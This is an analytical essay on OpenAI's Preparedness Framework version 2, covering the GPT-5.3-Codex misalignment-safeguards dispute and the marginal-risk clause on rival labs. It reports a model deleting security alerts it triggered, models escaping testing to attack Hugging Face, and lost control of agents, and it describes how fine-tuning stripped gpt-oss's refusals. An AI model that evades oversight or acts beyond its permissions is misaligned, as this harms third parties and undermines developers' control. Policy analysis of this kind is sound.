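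OpenAI applied the rule for released weights in August 2025, when it published two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability threshold.

A bigger gap is that version 2 covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release but does not define "frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as version 2 but published no safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Bogen criticised companies for using technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models. The SAG decides unclear cases, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", so outsiders may never learn that the group has excluded a model.

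### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a major cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI does not track this ability, but the framework's cybersecurity rules refer to it. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, version 2 requires safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions (misalignment) before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. This requirement applies whether or not the model has long-range autonomy, although the accompanying risk description concerns models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

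In April 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

The question became practical on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The SAG found the cyber safeguards sufficient, but these mainly protected against malicious users. OpenAI also monitored the model's use inside the company, though not in real time, and conceded that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

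OpenAI argued that no such report was necessary. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, calling the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own rules. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including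 the SAG, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Stein-Perlman's footnote weakens Calvin's argument, because it shows that a careful reader with no stake in the matter had found the wording unclear. It also does little to help OpenAI, because the problem had been public for almost ten months when the company announced its interpretation, in the same document that announced the model this interpretation exempted.

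The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one attack, the model found a key that gave it access to the security system, then deleted the alerts it had set off. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular.

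OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

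The dispute is partly about procedure, because version 2 lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. The company could have made that argument in a Safeguards Report, which the SAG would have had to assess. Instead, the group's opinion on autonomy became public through a spokesperson's statement. If long-range autonomy had been a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have had to set a threshold for it and test against it before release.

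The state does not appear to have announced any finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported new doubts about the misalignment safeguards, after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use where models had access to tools.

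California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and says the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a ruling may not settle what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

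## The clause on rival labs and the reaction to it

OpenAI normally sets safeguards according to what its own models can do. Section 4.3 of version 2, headed "Marginal risk", makes an exception that lets the company change its requirements if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI put conditions on this exception, but another part of the framework lets it take rivals into account without meeting those conditions.

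### The trigger and the conditions

For the clause to apply, the other company's system must have High or Critical capability in one of the Tracked Categories and lack safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. If the company can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area. A rival's reckless biology model would not justify weaker protection against hacking. OpenAI may make the change only if:

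- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Version 2 does not specify who confirms the trigger. The SAG would probably make a recommendation and leadership would decide, as with other safeguard decisions, but section 4.3 does not mention either of them or the board's committee. No outsider has to agree, and OpenAI would be judging a competitor's model, the competitor's safeguards and its own case for relaxing its requirements while having a commercial interest in the outcome.

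Some of this would be hard to confirm rigorously. OpenAI could test what a rival's released model can do, but if the model runs on the rival's own servers, OpenAI couldn't see many of its protections, such as how the rival monitors accounts. If a rival had built a model but not released it, OpenAI might have nothing to test. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only a rival that "releases" a system, so it may not have meant to include unreleased ones.

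OpenAI also does not define "comparable" safeguards or say who would receive the information showing that its own safeguards are better. It does not promise to restore its old requirements if the rival later fixes the problem, so a temporary lapse at another company could lead to a permanent change at OpenAI.

### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one more release adds to what already exists. Suppose, for example, that 100 people want to carry out a biological attack, and a rival's poorly protected model already enables 60 of them. OpenAI's model would enable none of them with full safeguards and 20 with weaker ones.

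If 18 of those 20 are among the 60 whom the rival's model already enables, OpenAI's weaker safeguards add two attackers, for a total of 62. Strict safeguards would then prevent few attacks and might mostly inconvenience legitimate users. But if only five of the 20 are among the 60, the weaker safeguards add 15 attackers, for a total of 75. Each model enables the same number of attackers in both cases, but the overlap between the two groups differs.

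Nobody can observe that overlap directly, because would-be attackers do not identify themselves or say which models they could use. It might be large if both models were free and easy to use, and small if the rival's model needed expensive hardware. The example also oversimplifies by treating each person as either enabled or not. Someone who would fail with either model alone may succeed with both, by using each to catch the other's mistakes.

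Small additions can also build up. If OpenAI's release raises the total number of attackers from 60 to 62, the next developer will compare its own model with a baseline of 62. Ten releases that each add two attackers would add 20 in total, even though no single company appeared to make much difference.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should limit this decline. If two companies both kept such a promise, neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. But if the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with very weak ones. The main limit would then be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI has not said how large an increase would be "meaningful".

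### Baseline risk in every judgement

Under section 4.2, the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models every time it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It looks at released models that have crossed the thresholds and at any public evidence of how their developers protect them. The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to this review, so OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking that section.

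Section 4.3 lets OpenAI change the level of protection it requires, while section 4.2 concerns whether a particular set of safeguards reaches that level. But the required level has no numerical definition; safeguards must only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The SAG could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI could say it had not adjusted its requirements. It would then have no duty under section 4.3 to acknowledge the decision or stay more protective than the rival.

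OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so if a comparison with a rival's model decided a release, that reasoning should include it, though perhaps only in summary. Rivals' models should not affect whether a model counts as High in biology, because that threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The SAG also has good reason to look at other models, since it cannot estimate what a release would add without knowing what is already available. But OpenAI could have kept this review and still applied the conditions whenever a rival's model changed the decision.

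OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 gives an example of a comparison with rivals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran on versions fine-tuned for misuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave more weight to the change in risk relative to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model once people have downloaded it. They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, which was below the High capability threshold.

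In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model at correcting laboratory protocols. On a new troubleshooting test, it clearly beat all three other open-weight models. In tests by SecureBio, it scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open-weight models. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

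The comparison was cautious in that the researchers did not fine-tune the other companies' models for misuse, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. But they measured what the models could do, not how many attackers would gain something they lacked. The baseline also changed during the work when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI did not need to invoke section 4.3 for this release, because even the fine-tuned model was below High.

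### A race to the bottom?

Goldman and Kahn reported the harshest reactions to the clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a sign of such a race. He inferred that nothing OpenAI says about AI safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

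Goldman and Kahn presented Tegmark's and Marcus's comments as criticism of one sentence in OpenAI's announcement, which said the company "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. The next sentence gives the conditions for doing so, which neither Tegmark nor Marcus addressed in their published remarks. Tegmark was talking more generally about companies racing to build AI smarter than people. Marcus's objection is more specific and partly right, because the clause does make OpenAI's commitments depend on its competitors. But OpenAI could always have rewritten a voluntary policy, and the clause at least commits it to announcing the change.

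The same article reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is only partly accurate. Section 4.3 covers Critical systems, so OpenAI could use it to lower the safeguards it requires for one, but the section's conditions would still apply, and OpenAI would still need safeguards stronger than the rival's. Version 2 also allows OpenAI to release a Critical model before any rival does, if it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra.

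The phrase "critical risk" also fits the 2023 ratings better than version 2, where "Critical" describes a model's capability rather than the risk left after safeguards. It is less clear whether OpenAI could use section 4.3 to relax the rule to halt development at Critical. It lists the rule among its safeguard guidelines, so a permissive reader could argue that OpenAI may adjust it too.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the clause good, and particularly liked the commitment to stay more protective than the rival. He did not trust OpenAI to keep it, but he thought that promising to make the claim publicly and share evidence for it was better than the alternative. He also suggested that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards were ever inadequate. This seems right, because a company with no acceptable way to lower its standards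 has a reason to insist that its safeguards are adequate even when they are not.

Mowshowitz accepted the logic, with reservations. He thought the clause would create good incentives if everyone could agree on what counts as dangerous. A company that released a model recklessly would free its competitors to follow, and OpenAI would draw attention to that company's behaviour. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain exactly what it had done.

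He also worried that two companies might accuse each other of being the reckless one. To prevent this, he suggested requiring OpenAI's model to be no more capable than the rival's and to have all of the rival's protections and more. A trusted third party would make the comparison. Even then, he thought OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially if the rival was well behind.

The limit on capability would be the most useful of these changes. OpenAI promises to compare its safeguards with the rival's, but it does not promise to compare the models themselves. Two models can both be rated High even if one is much more useful to an attacker, so OpenAI could release the stronger one with slightly better safeguards and still add considerable risk. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself. An outside assessor would therefore help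 too, provided that the rival cooperated or had published enough about its safeguards.

### No known use so far

There appears to be no public case of OpenAI invoking section 4.3 as of early December 2026, even after other developers released highly capable models that year, some with open weights.

A rival's open-weight model with High capability would be the clearest trigger for the clause, because OpenAI could download it and test it thoroughly. The model's built-in refusals would also be a weak safeguard. Wallace and colleagues found that some further training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its capabilities.

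OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use the clause with GPT-6 Astra, because meeting the stricter requirements had delayed parts of the model's development. But when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it justified the planned release by its own safeguards. It did not cite a rival's model then or in its launch post two days later. In August the company had been tightening its rules, and it wrote that its new security standards for research had caused "great cost and delays".

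OpenAI's tightening of its rules is weak evidence against the prediction of a race to the bottom. It came after OpenAI's own models had attacked another company, when relaxing the rules would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI may also have been unable to use the clause, if no rival had released a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection.

OpenAI cannot properly use section 4.3 without publicly acknowledging it, so the lack of an announcement suggests that it has not used the section. The same inference does not work for section 4.2, because the SAG may have given rivals' models some weight in any of its judgements without the public knowing.

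If OpenAI invoked the clause, it would also have to satisfy its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union. That document has no exception for rivals. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce it. The document also covers smaller disasters than version 2 does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Weaker safeguards might therefore barely affect the risk of severe harm as version 2 defines it, but still raise a risk that OpenAI has to control under the newer document.

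The European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows one use of comparisons between models. OpenAI says it need not update its safety report on a model at the usual six-month review if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. This is much less than section 4.3 allows. But OpenAI has not put a number on "acceptable" risk in the newer document either, and it lists market analyses among the sources for its risk assessments, so rivals' models could influence its judgement there too.
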